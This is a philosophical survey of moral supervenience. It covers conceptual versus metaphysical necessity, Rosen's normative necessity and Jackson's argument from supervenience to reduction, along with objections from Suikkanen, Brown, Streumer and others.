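None of this is decisive. Metaphysicians regularly use conceivability to argue about reality itself, and some philosophers doubt that there are any interesting conceptual truths. Matthew Kramer and others have denied that the puzzlement Hare described must be a sign of confusion about words. Perhaps supervenience is so obvious that when someone seems to deny it, we charitably guess that they mean something else. That guess is much less plausible when the person has a worked-out argument, as Rosen and Hattiangadi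 do.

Someone who judges two matching thefts differently may also be making a mistake that has nothing to do with meaning. One of the judgments may be false or unjustified, or the person may be judging in a morally objectionable way, for instance by going easy on a friend. Hare's observation is consistent with all of these explanations.

### Conceptual outside, metaphysical inside

Strong supervenience contains the word "necessarily" twice. The outer "necessarily" governs the whole claim, and the inner one governs the link between a particular base property and a moral property. If both express conceptual necessity, written □c, the claim is:

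□c ∀x ∀F ∈ A [Fx → ∃G ∈ B (Gx ∧ □c ∀y (Gy → Fy))]

This is very hard to believe. Suppose the lie that comforts the widow is wrong. The formula then implies that the lie has some base property G, perhaps its complete non-moral description, such that anything with G is wrong *by the meaning of "wrong"*. A utilitarian who knew the complete description and still called the lie right would be making the same sort of mistake as someone who speaks of a married bachelor. But utilitarians and Kantians seem to understand each other and still disagree about the lie.

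Hattiangadi supports this point by imagining a community whose language is almost exactly like English. Its members use "pleasure", "pain" and "torture" as we do, but they accept that whatever is painful is to some extent good. If our own principles were part of the meaning of "good", these people would mean something else by the word and we would not be disagreeing with them, but surely we are.

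Hare and Blackburn seem to have retreated to the weak form for this reason, which keeps only the outer necessity. Strandberg (2023), in *Realist dependence and irrealist butterflies*, gives two reasons for thinking that this concedes too much. If an act with exactly the same non-moral properties could fail to be right in another world, it seems a coincidence that acts with those properties are right in ours, and we can hardly say that this act is right *because* it has them. Thought experiments would also be pointless, because we could infer nothing about our own world from what we concluded about an imagined one.

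Strandberg therefore defends a mixed thesis, on which the outer necessity is conceptual and the inner one is metaphysical (□m):

□c ∀x ∀F ∈ A [Fx → ∃G ∈ B (Gx ∧ □m ∀y (Gy → Fy))]

On this view, anyone who understands moral words is in a position to know that every wrong act has some base property that guarantees wrongness in every world, even if they don't know which property it is. Similarly, someone might know, just from understanding the word "gold", that some inner constitution makes a thing gold, without knowing that it involves 79 protons. In Strandberg's version, G is a set of non-moral properties with nothing superfluous in it. If a theft would have been wrong whatever the colour of the drawer, the colour is not in the set.

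Strandberg uses the mixed thesis to argue for realism and against non-cognitivism, the family of views that includes expressivism. Non-cognitivists treat supervenience as a demand for consistent attitudes towards things one believes to be alike. This readily explains why the outer necessity is conceptual, since moral language is supposed to influence behaviour and erratic attitudes would be a poor guide. But metaphysical necessity connects properties or facts, and Strandberg doubts that non-cognitivists can derive it from a relation between attitudes and beliefs. He argues that realists can explain both necessities through the connection between moral properties and moral reasons, and can extend the explanation to other normative notions.

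The mixed thesis fits the evidence better than the purely conceptual or the weak version, but Strandberg's two objections to the weak version do not establish that the inner necessity is *metaphysical*. A necessity that covered all worlds with our moral principles would also make thought experiments informative and rule out mere coincidence within those worlds. Strandberg mentions this alternative in a note and reports that several critics find it too weak to account for moral dependence, but he does not argue against it himself.

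Philosophers who distrust metaphysical necessity can instead say that any two *conceptually* possible things that are alike in all base respects are alike in all moral respects. This doesn't commit them to any particular link between descriptions of acts and moral verdicts. But if meaning alone rules out neither the utilitarian world nor the Kantian one, both are conceptually possible, and the two lies to the widow are a counterexample. A defender has to insist that one of these worlds contains a hidden conceptual error, which brings back the problem of treating a serious moral opponent as confused.

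### Conceivable worlds and the plutonium reply

Hattiangadi also appeals to conceivability, but to argue against strong supervenience. Let N be a complete description of the natural facts of our world, T the statement that there is nothing beyond what N requires, and M any moral truth, such as that one ought to kill one person to save five (if that is a truth). Strong supervenience on the natural facts implies that N and T together necessitate M.

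1. It is conceivable that N and T are true and M is false. People who think one must not kill the one may be mistaken, but they are not confused about the natural facts or about the word "ought".
2. In moral matters of this kind, what is conceivable is possible.
3. So there is a possible world that matches ours in every natural fact but not in every moral fact, and strong supervenience is false.

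The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies to the argument with an analogy. Someone who has forgotten that plutonium's atomic number is 94 can conceive of its being 100 and also of its being 110. They would not conclude that one possible plutonium atom has 100 protons and another has 110, because if any plutonium atom has 100 protons, they all do. Similarly, we can suppose that utilitarianism is true and suppose that it is false, because we aren't certain. It is much harder to make sense of two worlds that are alike in every base respect, with utilitarianism true in only one of them.

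Hattiangadi anticipates a comparison with chemistry. "Water" refers to whatever substance fills our lakes and rivers, so we had to discover its nature, and the discovery revealed a necessity that was not in our concept. Non-naturalists deny that "good" refers to a natural property with a hidden structure. Hattiangadi argues that it refers to the same property however the actual world turns out to be, so no discovery can show that a coherently described situation is impossible. This answer works only against non-naturalists, as Hattiangadi intends, because naturalists can say that goodness is like water in this respect.

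Non-naturalists can appeal to arithmetic instead. We can conceive of an unsettled conjecture being true and of its being false, although one of these is impossible. Hattiangadi would then ask why non-naturalists think moral principles are necessary, given that they refuse to explain the necessity by the meanings of words or by identifying moral properties with natural ones. That question is reasonable, but someone who can't answer it hasn't thereby conceived of two matching worlds that differ morally.

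Alison Hills (2009) argues that we can conceive of two worlds that match in natural facts and differ morally. With a minor and debatable act, such as a lie told from kindness, we can easily imagine that it was permissible and also that it was not. We can't imagine a world in which Hitler did everything he actually did and was a moral paragon, but Hills suggests that this is because we find it distasteful to try, and that our failure therefore shows little about what is possible.

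The point about distaste is a fair reason not to rely on horrific examples. But the example of the kind lie is open to the same reply as that of plutonium's atomic number, since we may be able to imagine either verdict only because we are unsure which is correct. Distaste also cannot explain every failure of imagination. Suppose two drivers park illegally in the same way, for the same reasons and with the same effects, but only one of them does wrong. This is baffling, even though nobody is too disgusted to imagine it.

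### Rosen's normative necessity

Rosen thinks that moral principles are necessary in a sense that falls short of truth in every possible world. Vogelmann (2023), in *Robust Ethical Realism, Necessary Truths and the Miracle of Morality*, gives the definition from Rosen's 2020 paper. A proposition p is normatively necessary at a world w if and only if:

- p is true at w, and
- whatever wholly non-normative proposition q we choose, it is true at w that p would still have held if q had been true.

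A proposition p is normatively necessary at a world w if p is true at w and would still have been true whatever wholly non-normative proposition q had been true. In symbols, p ∧ ∀q (q □→ p) is true at w. Suppose it is normatively necessary that killing for money is wrong. Then it would still have been wrong if everyone had approved of it, if human beings had never learned to speak, or if gravity had been twice as strong. There may still be a world just like ours in all non-normative respects where killing for money is fine. The conditionals don't rule this out, because they concern only the nearest worlds where q is true, and those worlds keep our moral principles.

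Every metaphysically necessary truth is also normatively necessary, because it is true in every world that the definition's conditionals concern. Rosen's distinctive claim is that some moral principles are normatively necessary but not metaphysically necessary. He proposes that moral supervenience holds only with normative necessity, so two worlds that share our moral principles differ morally only if they also differ in the base.

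Ordinary judgments fit this proposal as well as they fit the stronger one. Vogelmann draws an analogy with the question of whether a human being could jump ten metres high. We say no without asking which world the jumper lives in, because we are tacitly considering only worlds with our laws of nature. Our answer doesn't commit us to thinking that those laws hold in every world. If someone asks whether Pete has a reason to avoid terrible pain, we likewise say yes without asking which moral principles hold where Pete lives.

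The same is true of how philosophers test moral principles. Someone proposes that it is always wrong to break a promise, and a critic describes a person who breaks a lunch appointment to pull a child out of a river. The example refutes the proposal by showing that the principle does not hold in every possible case, so it is not normatively necessary. This procedure is the same whether or not the correct principle also holds in worlds with a different morality.

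Many people strongly feel that a matching but innocent embezzlement is impossible *without qualification*. Rosen offers two explanations. Worlds with other moral principles are extremely remote, so our judgments about them may be unreliable. Such an embezzlement is also normatively impossible, and we may be mistaking this for metaphysical impossibility. Both explanations are plausible, but they only weaken the evidence against his view. If we are poor judges of such remote worlds, we can't use our judgments to show that moral principles vary among them either.

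Rosen therefore needs a separate argument, and *What Is Normative Necessity* derives one from non-naturalism and Kit Fine's theory of metaphysical necessity. Vogelmann's reconstruction runs roughly as follows, on the simplifying assumption that wrongness is the only normative property.

1. Every metaphysically necessary truth holds because of the nature of some thing or things. Water is necessarily a compound, for example, because being H₂O is part of what water is.
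2. Take every possible wrong act and write out its complete non-normative description: D₁, D₂, and so on. If strong supervenience is true, anything that fits one of these descriptions is wrong. So, necessarily, an act is wrong if and only if it fits D₁ or D₂ or one of the others.
3. By step 1, this equivalence must hold because of the nature of wrongness together with the natures of the non-normative properties in the descriptions.
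4. Whatever follows from the natures of several things together follows logically from what each contributes separately. Wrongness must therefore contribute some condition φ, such that it is part of the nature of wrongness that an act is wrong if and only if it meets φ. The non-normative properties must contribute the link between φ and the long list of descriptions.
5. Since non-normative natures are enough to link φ to the list, φ is itself non-normative. It tells us in non-normative terms what it is for an act to be wrong, which is what naturalists believe and non-naturalists deny.

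A non-naturalist who accepts steps 1 and 4 must give up strong supervenience. Vogelmann thinks the argument is powerful but not a proof. If there are several normative properties, a non-naturalist might say that their natures fix non-normative conditions for all of them jointly, although none has a non-normative definition by itself. Rosen counts this as naturalism too. Vogelmann sees no reason for non-naturalists to agree, but admits that the two views then start to become hard to tell apart. Naturalists can accept the whole argument and keep strong supervenience, because they already believe the argument's conclusion.

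In *Scanlon's modal metaphysics*, Rosen (2017) recommends the same position to T. M. Scanlon, who holds that facts about people's reasons follow from contingent non-normative facts together with "pure" normative principles. Scanlon suggests that the pure principles are metaphysically necessary. Rosen argues that Scanlon, given his other commitments, would do better to regard some of them as metaphysically contingent and necessary only in a weaker sense.

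### What contingent principles would cost

James Dreier objected in 2019 that Rosen's view allows an especially objectionable kind of moral luck. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the worry is that if the principles are contingent, there may be a world where a parent loves a child exactly as I love mine, but that love is evil or morally indifferent. It is hard to believe that I am merely lucky that my love is good.

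Rosen can say that luck usually concerns what could easily have happened. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody is lucky because a pedestrian could easily have been there. On Rosen's definition, no change in the non-normative facts would have made love evil, so the parent's position is much more secure than the driver's. I think this answers part of the worry, though perhaps not all of it, because the parent wanted to hear that love like this could not have been bad, and Rosen can say that only in a restricted sense of "could".

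Vogelmann accepts much of Rosen's case but finds a different problem in it, which he calls the miracle objection. Morality gives special value to persons. If its principles are contingent, they might have been indifferent or hostile to persons. Persons might also never have existed. Yet persons exist and the principles give them special value. The realists Vogelmann has in mind hold that moral facts have no effects on the physical world and do not depend on what anybody thinks, so on their view neither fact can explain the other. He compares them to someone who believes that human beings appeared on Earth fully formed, and who should therefore be astonished that the planet supplies everything humans need.

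The miracle objection concerns a match between the moral principles and the kinds of beings that exist, whereas the evolutionary debunking argument concerns a match between moral facts and our *beliefs* about them. Realists often answer the debunking argument by saying that evolution gave us a capacity for reflection that can track moral facts. Even if it did, that would not explain why the principles match the beings that exist. But the miracle objection has to assume that this match is improbable. A fact can be contingent without being improbable, and nobody has a way of measuring how many of the possible moralities are friendly to persons. Without such a measure, we know only that the match has no explanation, which is a problem, but a smaller one than a miracle.

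Marc Lange asks what kind of necessity this is in *What Would Normative Necessity Be* (2018). Rosen's definition describes precisely how firmly a principle holds when we vary the other facts, but it leaves open why the principle holds that firmly. Philosophers who think the laws of nature are contingent face a similar question, and most don't regard it as fatal to their view.

Streumer needs more than Rosen's restricted version, since the claim he defends in *Standing up for supervenience* covers all possible worlds. He advises rejecting a challenger's premise rather than supervenience, which here would mean giving up Fine's theory of necessity, the separability principle in step 4, or non-naturalism itself. Giving up non-naturalism would suit Streumer, since his claim is a premise in a well-known argument against irreducibly normative properties. A committed non-naturalist will weigh these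 options differently, and I see no neutral way to settle the matter.

In *Moral Contingency and Moral Supervenience*, Bedke (2025) describes a conflict between two ideas that are now both popular. The first is that there is no moral difference without a descriptive one, and the second is that contingent moral principles help to ground particular moral facts. If the principles are contingent, it seems that two worlds could differ in them without differing descriptively. Adding the principles to the supervenience base would not be a good solution, because they are moral facts and the claim would become partly trivial. Restricting the claim to worlds with the same principles, as Rosen does, more accurately reflects what contingentists can offer.

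Alexios Stamatiadis-Bréhier's *Neo-Humean Moral Contingentism* (2025) takes its label from the Humean view that laws of nature summarise the pattern of particular events and do not govern them. If moral principles were summaries of this kind, it would be unsurprising that they varied between worlds. But contingentists usually rely on principles to explain why matching acts in the same world have the same moral status, and a summary of which acts are wrong doesn't obviously explain why any of them is wrong.

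### "Brave", "cruel" and the facts underneath

Jonathan Dancy and Roberts argue against supervenience without supposing that moral principles vary. They start from what philosophers call thick words, such as "brave" and "cruel", which both describe and evaluate. "Good" and "right" are thin by comparison. Nobody could correctly call Monty Python's Sir Robin brave for running away from a battle, even if he ought to have run away.

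Roberts asks what makes a particular act wrong, then asks what explains each answer. The act was wrong because it was cruel, and cruel because it gratuitously harmed an innocent person. It was gratuitous because nothing justified it, the harm consisted in a malicious deceit, and the victim was innocent because they had done nothing wrong. Each answer contains further evaluative words. Roberts thinks this could go on indefinitely, so that we never reach a purely non-normative description of what made the act wrong.

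If so, we may be misreading our thought experiments. When we imagine a second genocide that is just like the first in every other respect, we probably copy its cruelty and injustice along with the deaths. The exercise then shows only that a moral difference requires *some* further difference, which may itself be evaluative, and not that it requires a difference in the non-normative base. Roberts raises the same objection to comparisons of whole worlds, so switching to global supervenience doesn't avoid it.

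Suppose Doris runs into a burning house in two possible worlds. Every movement is the same in both, and so are her fear, her beliefs about the danger, her reason for going in, and everything before and after. It is very hard to believe that she is brave in only one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy even suggests that supervenience is more plausible for thick properties than for thin ones. We may be unable to say in neutral words what all brave acts have in common, but it doesn't follow that bravery can vary while everything neutral stays the same.

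Roberts grants that her views about thick concepts are compatible with supervenience, but she thinks nobody has established that supervenience is a conceptual truth. She argues this well. Understanding the word "cruel" doesn't seem to require believing that every chain of moral explanation ends in non-normative facts. Doris's case gives us a reason to think supervenience is true, but not a reason to think that anyone who doubts it has misunderstood a word.

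### Moral judgments in other times and places

In *The Dubious Moral Supervenience Thesis* (2017), Harrison argues that only people who are already reductionists have a good reason to accept the global thesis. He considers three common motives for accepting it, which concern the grounding of moral facts, the thought of horrendous deeds becoming acceptable, and the authority of moral norms. He argues that each involves a mistake, a dubious assumption, or a tacit reliance on reductionism.

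Harrison also offers positive evidence against supervenience. Most moral realists believe that competent people are fairly reliable judges of moral facts. Yet competent people in different periods and places have reached different considered judgments. If these people are reliable, the obvious inference is that moral facts vary from one region or century to another, as the physical landscape does. Two acts could then differ in when and where they happened, match in every other non-moral respect, and yet not both be wrong. We could save supervenience by including time and place in the base, but Harrison thinks this makes it trivial.

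The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because people in different centuries usually also differed in their beliefs about the facts, and were often judging practices that were only superficially similar. Competent judges also disagree within a single town in a single year, where date and place cannot explain the disagreement. Whatever does explain it may well explain the disagreements between centuries too.

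Even if Harrison is right about variation over time, the global thesis could survive. Two worlds that match completely also match in the order of their events, so whatever was wrong in the early part of one history would be wrong in the early part of the other. Harrison claims only that, without the thesis about individual acts, we have no reason left to believe the global thesis. But someone can doubt that morality is uniform across history and still find it incredible that two identical histories should differ morally.

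### What one may assert, and what it costs

The table lists the claims from weakest to strongest. Except in the last two rows, nothing depends on what moral words mean.

| Claim | What one may assert | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Matching acts in the same world have the same moral status. | Almost nothing, but it gives no support to judgments about what would have been wrong in other circumstances. |
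| Strong, with normative necessity | Matching acts have the same status in all worlds that share our moral principles. | One has to live with the possibility of remote worlds where love is worthless, and give up arguments that need every possible world. |
| Strong, with metaphysical necessity | Matching acts have the same status in every possible world. | Non-naturalists have to reject a premise of Rosen's argument and say why moral principles could not have been different. |
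| Mixed | The previous claim is true, and anyone who fully understands moral words can see that it is. | One has to say that Rosen, Hattiangadi and Roberts have overlooked something in the meaning of words they use perfectly well. |
| Conceptual throughout | The meanings of moral words settle the status of every fully described act. | Utilitarians and Kantians turn out to be disagreeing about words, or at least one side does not understand its own. |

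The judgments about cases directly support the second row. To reach the third, we need either Sidgwick's refusal to accept unexplained variation, in a wide sense that covers principles, or a theory such as naturalism that makes the principles necessary. I find the wide sense attractive, and most philosophers in the debate accept the third row. But an opponent can consistently deny the third row, so anyone who uses metaphysical supervenience in an argument against non-naturalists should explain why non-naturalists ought to accept it. The fourth row adds little to such an argument unless the argument depends on what competent speakers must accept, as Blackburn's argument against realism does.

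## Arguing from supervenience to reduction

Suppose a non-naturalist grants that matching acts have the same moral status in every possible world. Frank Jackson argued in 1998 that this concession leaves no room for moral properties of their own kind. Suikkanen, in *Non-Naturalism*, restates the argument for single acts. For wrongness, it runs like this:

1. Take every possible wrong act and write out its complete base description, including its relations to everything else in its world. Call these descriptions D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on.
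2. Join them with "or" to make one long predicate, D: "is D₁ or D₂ or D₃ or …".
3. Every wrong act satisfies D, because its own description is on the list.
4. Every act that satisfies D is wrong. An innocent act that satisfied D would match some wrong act in every base respect, and supervenience rules that out.
5. So D and "wrong" are *necessarily coextensive*: in every possible world they are true of exactly the same acts.
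6. D expresses a property, and that property is of the same kind as those in the base.
7. Necessarily coextensive predicates express the same property.
8. So wrongness is a base property.

Jackson's base contains whatever descriptive words pick out, so for him wrongness is a descriptive property. The conclusion changes with the base. If the base contains all the non-moral facts, for instance, some of the descriptions may mention divine commands, so step 8 doesn't amount to naturalism.

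Allan Gibbard reached a similar conclusion from expressivism. He considers someone with a plan for every possible situation: do A₁ in circumstances C₁, A₂ in C₂, and so on. For this person, in every world, an act is what one ought to do if and only if it is A₁ in C₁, or A₂ in C₂, or one of the others. Suikkanen points out that expressivism is used here only to establish supervenience, which non-naturalists accept anyway, and that the rest of the argument relies on step 7.

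### Three profiles out of sixteen

The money-taking case can serve as a model if we add a fourth fact, whether someone deceived the owner. That gives 2⁴ = 16 profiles. We stipulate that a person acts wrongly if and only if they take the money when no life depends on it, and either the owner does not consent or someone has deceived the owner. Nobody acts wrongly in the eight profiles where the money stays in the drawer. The other eight are:

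| Owner consents | A life depends on it | Owner deceived | Verdict on taking the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | wrong |
| no | no | yes | wrong |
| yes | no | yes | wrong |
| yes | no | no | not wrong |
| no | yes | no | not wrong |
| no | yes | yes | not wrong |
| yes | yes | no | not wrong |
| yes | yes | yes | not wrong |

Let T stand for taking the money, C for consent, L for a life depending on it, F for the owner having been fooled, and W for "wrong". With ¬ for "not", ∨ for "or" and ↔ for "if and only if", steps 1 to 5 give:

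W ↔ (T ∧ ¬C ∧ ¬L ∧ ¬F) ∨ (T ∧ ¬C ∧ ¬L ∧ F) ∨ (T ∧ C ∧ ¬L ∧ F)

Suppose supervenience fails, and two people each trick an owner into consenting. Their acts match in all four facts, but only one is wrong. If the disjunction includes their shared profile, it is true of an act that isn't wrong, and if it omits the profile, it misses an act that is. No selection from the sixteen profiles would then match wrongness.

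As long as supervenience holds, the construction works however strange the verdicts are. There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to assign one of two verdicts to each profile, and each has a matching disjunction. (If nothing is wrong, the list is empty and the matching property is one that nothing could have.) Our three disjuncts condense into a short rule, T ∧ ¬L ∧ (¬C ∨ F). If we had settled the verdicts by tossing a coin, there would still have been a disjunction, but probably no short rule. We therefore can't infer from steps 1 to 5 whether wrong acts have anything in common apart from being wrong.

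### From worlds to acts

Jackson's premise is global supervenience. Williamson (2001), in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, objects that coextension follows only from stronger and more dubious supervenience claims.

An earlier statement of the argument, by Jackson and Pettit (1995) in *Comments On Van Roojen*, shows the difficulty. They start with a moral sentence such as "someone has acted wrongly", describe in full each world where it is true, and join those descriptions with "or". By global supervenience, the resulting sentence is true in the same worlds as the original. But this only pairs moral *sentences* with descriptive ones. "Wrong" is a predicate of acts, and a description of a whole world might settle that exactly one of three matching people is good without settling which, as with Ann, Bea and Cat. Jackson wrote in 1998 that the argument carries over to predicates.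 Schmitt and Schroeder reply that it does so only if global supervenience implies strong individual supervenience.

The argument is fairly easy to repair. One can start from strong individual supervenience, as Suikkanen does, or from strong global supervenience with a base rich enough for Stalnaker's theorem. Few non-naturalists will want to object here, because they would have to say that two exactly matching acts could differ morally as long as their worlds had the right overall pattern.

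### When the list is infinite

The real list would be infinitely long, and so might each description on it. Nobody could write it down or understand the resulting predicate. Defenders answer that they care whether the reduction is possible in principle, not whether people could state it. Glanzberg (2018), in *Supervenience and Infinitary Logic*, notes that the infinity alone has troubled some philosophers, whereas logicians, who have studied infinitely long combinations in depth, tend to react differently.

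The list may also be too long even for infinitary logic. In *Global Supervenience Without Reducibility*, Leuenberger (2018) considers a language in which any set of formulas, however large, can be joined with "or". But some collections, such as the collection of all sets, are too big to be sets. Leuenberger proves that the properties definable from a set of base properties form a set only if there is an upper limit on how many things a possible world can contain.

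Leuenberger gives two reasons to doubt that there is such a limit on how many individuals a world can contain. First, if a world can contain one duplicate of David Lewis, it seems that it can contain two, or any infinite number, and a cut-off would be arbitrary. Second, a limit would make some statement of the form "there are fewer than κ individuals" a necessary truth, where κ is an infinite number. We could hardly know this just by thinking, yet it would be quite unlike "water is H₂O", the usual sort of necessary truth that we have to discover, because it contains no name for a person or a kind of stuff. He concludes, while granting step 7, that some properties supervene globally on a base without being definable from it.

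If he is right, supervenience does not guarantee reduction for every class of properties. But wrongness may not be one of the exceptions. If an act's moral status depends only on a region of limited size, such as one containing the manager, the clients and all the consequences, we don't need to describe ever larger worlds, and the list should be short enough to form a set.

### Whether the list expresses a property

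Step 6 assumes that we can build new properties with "and", "or" and "not". A set of properties is *closed* under these operations if it already contains everything that can be built from its members. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether closure is legitimate depends on what properties are. If a property is whatever a predicate expresses, disjunctive predicates express disjunctive properties. If properties are universals, features literally present in each thing that has them, there may be no disjunctive ones. If properties are ways a thing might be, no set of them is closed, because nothing could be both square and not square.

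Jackson does not need full closure, however. Each description on his list fits some possible act, so it is at least possible for an act to satisfy D. In 1984, Jaegwon Kim gave a similar argument about supervenient properties in general. He defended building new properties on the grounds that scientists combine their basic predicates freely, without checking that everything a new predicate covers is alike in some respect. As Leuenberger puts it, a physicist who defines a new property from physical ones is still doing physics. He adds that this holds only for properties defined by logical operations, since being a set whose only member is an electron is hardly a physical property.

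Even negating a base property can yield a property outside the base, as with the cat that isn't igneous. So D might express a property without expressing a *base* property. Majors (2005), in *Moral Discourse and Descriptive Properties*, criticises Jackson and Gibbard on this point. He holds that things that share a property of some kind must have something in common that is visible at the level of that kind. On this principle, acts that share a descriptive property would have to be alike in some descriptive respect.

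Stratton-Lake (2018), in *Necessarily co-extensive predicates and reduction*, reaches a similar conclusion by treating predicates as labels. When astronomers learned that "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" name the same planet, they learned that there was one planet, not two, but nothing about what sort of planet it was. Likewise, if we learn that "wrong" and D express the same property, we learn only that there is one property. Chemists did learn the nature of water when they discovered that it is H₂O, but they discovered this by examining the substance, and the coextension of the two predicates followed. To find out whether wrongness is descriptive, we would have to examine wrong acts and look for a descriptive way in which they are all alike.

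The small model contains such a respect, namely taking money that nobody urgently needs without the owner's informed consent. The coin-toss version probably does not. Bart Streumer, who defends Jackson's argument, avoids the issue by counting a property as descriptive if and only if a descriptive predicate can ascribe it. That makes step 6 true by definition, but less of a threat to non-naturalism. Streumer also counts a property as normative if and only if a normative predicate can ascribe it, so wrongness would still be normative. A non-naturalist could accept the label "descriptive" and still say that wrongness is as special as ever.

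### One property or two

Most critics attack step 7. Jackson and Pettit themselves call the coextension "not a proof" of identity, only a very strong case for it, and Jackson later called it a "strong but not apodictic" reason.

The standard counterexamples come from mathematics. In every possible world, a closed figure with straight sides has three sides if and only if it has three angles. Yet being trilateral seems to concern sides, while being triangular seems to concern angles. Similarly, being the only even prime number seems different from being the positive square root of 4. Jackson and Pettit distinguish concepts from properties, and reply that in such cases we have two concepts of the same property.

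Elliott Sober tried to settle the dispute with an example of two machines. One detects closed figures with any number of straight sides, and the other detects anything with three angles. A triangle sets off both. According to Sober, being a closed straight-sided figure with *three sides* sets off only the first machine, and being a closed straight-sided figure with *three angles* sets off only the second, so the two properties have different causal powers and are therefore distinct. Suikkanen finds the example appealing but admits that it is controversial. A sceptic could say that being closed and straight-sided sets off the first machine and having three angles sets off the second, and that the two more complex properties add nothing.

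Jackson and Streumer also worry about positing too many properties. One can make up endless predicates that are true of the same things in every possible world, and it would be absurd if each had its own property. But non-naturalists can agree that most of these predicates share a property and deny only that all of them do.

Kit Fine's work on essence, the study of what it is to be a given thing, gives a more general reason for doubt. Socrates and the set that contains only him cannot exist without each other, but Fine pointed out in 1994 that belonging to a set seems to be no part of what Socrates is. If facts about what a thing is can be finer-grained than facts about what is necessary, then what it is to be wrong may differ from what it is to satisfy D, even though no possible act has one property without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many philosophers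 now doubt that necessity is the basic tool for explaining what things are. It also notes that critics, including more recently Billy Dunaway and Victor Moberger, have concentrated on the step from necessary coextension to identity.

Suikkanen proposes using Leibniz's law to settle questions of identity, according to which x and y are identical if and only if they share all their properties. Properties themselves have properties. Redness, for example, has the property of being a colour. Non-naturalists believe that moral properties have at least three features that D lacks.

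- We can know by reflection alone, once we have the relevant facts, that an act is wrong. To find out whether it satisfies D, we would need to investigate all its natural properties.
- An act is wrong because of *some* of its base properties, such as the lack of consent. It satisfies D because of all of them together, the colour of the drawer included, and only in the thin sense in which grass is green or blue because it is green.
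- Wrongness is normative by its very nature: it bears on what to do. A natural property may bear on what to do, but this is a further fact about it.

Suikkanen then presents Jackson with a dilemma. To assert step 7, Jackson must hold that wrongness does not really have these features. If he merely assumes this, he begs the question against non-naturalists. If he has a separate argument for it, that argument already refutes them, and the long disjunction is unnecessary.

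Suikkanen sees one way out, through a general theory on which coextensive properties cannot differ. On one such theory, a property is just a function that assigns to each world the set of things that have the property there. Since wrongness and D yield the same set in every world, they would be the same function. But this theory also counts any random selection of objects from every world as a property, and it is hard to believe that belonging to such a selection is a genuine way for something to be. The theory also has to explain sentences such as "courage is a virtue", which seem to be about properties themselves.

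Streumer suggested to Suikkanen that the three features belong to our *concept* of rightness, not to the property. This is plausible for knowledge by reflection, since how we can come to know something often depends on how we think about it. It is much less plausible for the second feature. Suikkanen replies that the concept of wrongness is not something an act has because of some of its natural properties. What makes an act wrong also doesn't seem to depend on how anyone thinks about it. The second feature is therefore the best reason to distinguish wrongness from D.

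Jackson also objects that separate moral properties would be idle. He argues that we have reason enough not to do an act if it will kill many people and save nobody, without adding that it is wrong. Suikkanen answers that the objection applies equally to Jackson's own candidate for wrongness, because nobody needs the further reason that the act satisfies an infinite disjunction.

### Brown's argument from redundancy

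In 2011 Campbell Brown tried to avoid appealing directly to step 7. Brown holds that we should believe in only as many properties as we need to tell possible worlds apart. A property is *redundant* if we could tell apart just as many worlds without it. If moral properties supervene on descriptive ones, any non-descriptive moral property would be redundant. Brown claims that there are no redundant properties, and concludes that all moral properties are descriptive.

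If we run the test on the sixteen profiles and delete the verdicts, we can still tell all sixteen apart by the other four facts. If we keep the verdicts and delete the fact about deception, seven pairs of profiles become indistinguishable. So deception helps to distinguish the profiles, and wrongness doesn't. Brown later limited the ban to simple properties. Being both red and square doesn't help us tell worlds apart once we have redness and squareness, but it is harmless because it is built from them.

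Wielenberg (2011), in *The Failure of Brown's New Supervenience Argument*, objects that the ban rules out too much. Suppose a God necessarily exists, knows everything and is never wrong. Then, necessarily, a proposition is true if and only if God believes it, so being true and being believed by God are both redundant. Brown would have to conclude that there is no such God or that there are no truths. The ban would also refute the view that conscious experiences are distinct from physical properties but necessarily accompany them. Wielenberg thinks these questions should not be so easy to settle. He adds that people believe in irreducible moral properties for reasons unconnected with telling worlds apart. Michael Huemer says we simply see that some events are good, and David Enoch argues that we cannot deliberate without assuming that irreducible normative truths exist.

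Brown (2012), in *Still No Redundant Properties*, replies that the ban does not imply atheism. Perhaps "true" and "believed by God" express a single property, or perhaps one of them expresses no property. A predicate can be true of things without expressing a property, as "does not instantiate itself" shows. Brown grants that Huemer's appearances are *a* reason to believe in irreducible properties but thinks that parsimony outweighs it. Similarly, some people feel the presence of dead relatives, but we can explain that feeling without ghosts.

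The reply about God succeeds, but the comparison with ghosts relies on much more than supervenience. We dismiss ghosts because we have a better explanation of why people sense them. Harman and Sturgeon disagreed about whether we have an equally good explanation of moral experience that leaves out moral facts. If Harman is right that we do, non-naturalists are in trouble whether or not moral properties are redundant in Brown's sense. But a property's failure to distinguish between worlds is a poor reason to reject it if Sturgeon is right that we don't.

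### Streumer's attempt to leave supervenience out

Streumer extends Jackson's conclusion to all normative properties, including those of being a reason for an action or a belief, but his goal isn't to defend naturalism. In *Are normative properties descriptive properties?* (2011), he argues that if normative properties are descriptive, it must be possible to say which descriptive properties they are. In his book *Unbelievable Errors* (2017), he argues that normative properties would have to be descriptive but could not be. He concludes that there are no normative properties, so nobody has a reason to do or believe anything.

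Stratton-Lake thinks this conclusion gives us a reason to reject step 7. We are surer that rape is wrong than we are of any theory about when two predicates express the same property. This is a fair response to Streumer's position as a whole, but it does not help against Jackson, who thinks that rape *is* wrong and that its wrongness is a descriptive property.

Since supervenience has become controversial, Streumer also offers an argument that does not mention it. Suppose some simple moral theory is correct, for example that, necessarily, an act is right if and only if it maximises happiness. Then "right" is necessarily coextensive with "maximises happiness", and by step 7 the two predicates express the same property. Streumer adds that whether normative properties are descriptive cannot depend on which moral theory is correct, so they are descriptive even if the assumption about happiness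 is false.

Elson (2019), in *Can Streumer Simply Avoid Supervenience?*, traces supervenience to the word "necessarily" in a moral theory. If acts in every possible world are right exactly when they have a certain descriptive property, then any two worlds that match descriptively must also match in what is right. Elson compares two other theories. The first is only about the actual world, where acts are right if and only if they maximise happiness, so it doesn't imply that rightness is necessarily coextensive with a descriptive property. On the second, every logically possible way of distributing rightness over descriptive properties occurs in some world. Buying coffee on a Wednesday is then right in one world and wrong in a descriptively identical one, and no descriptive predicate is coextensive with "right" in every world. Streumer's argument works for a moral theory only if the theory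 implies supervenience.

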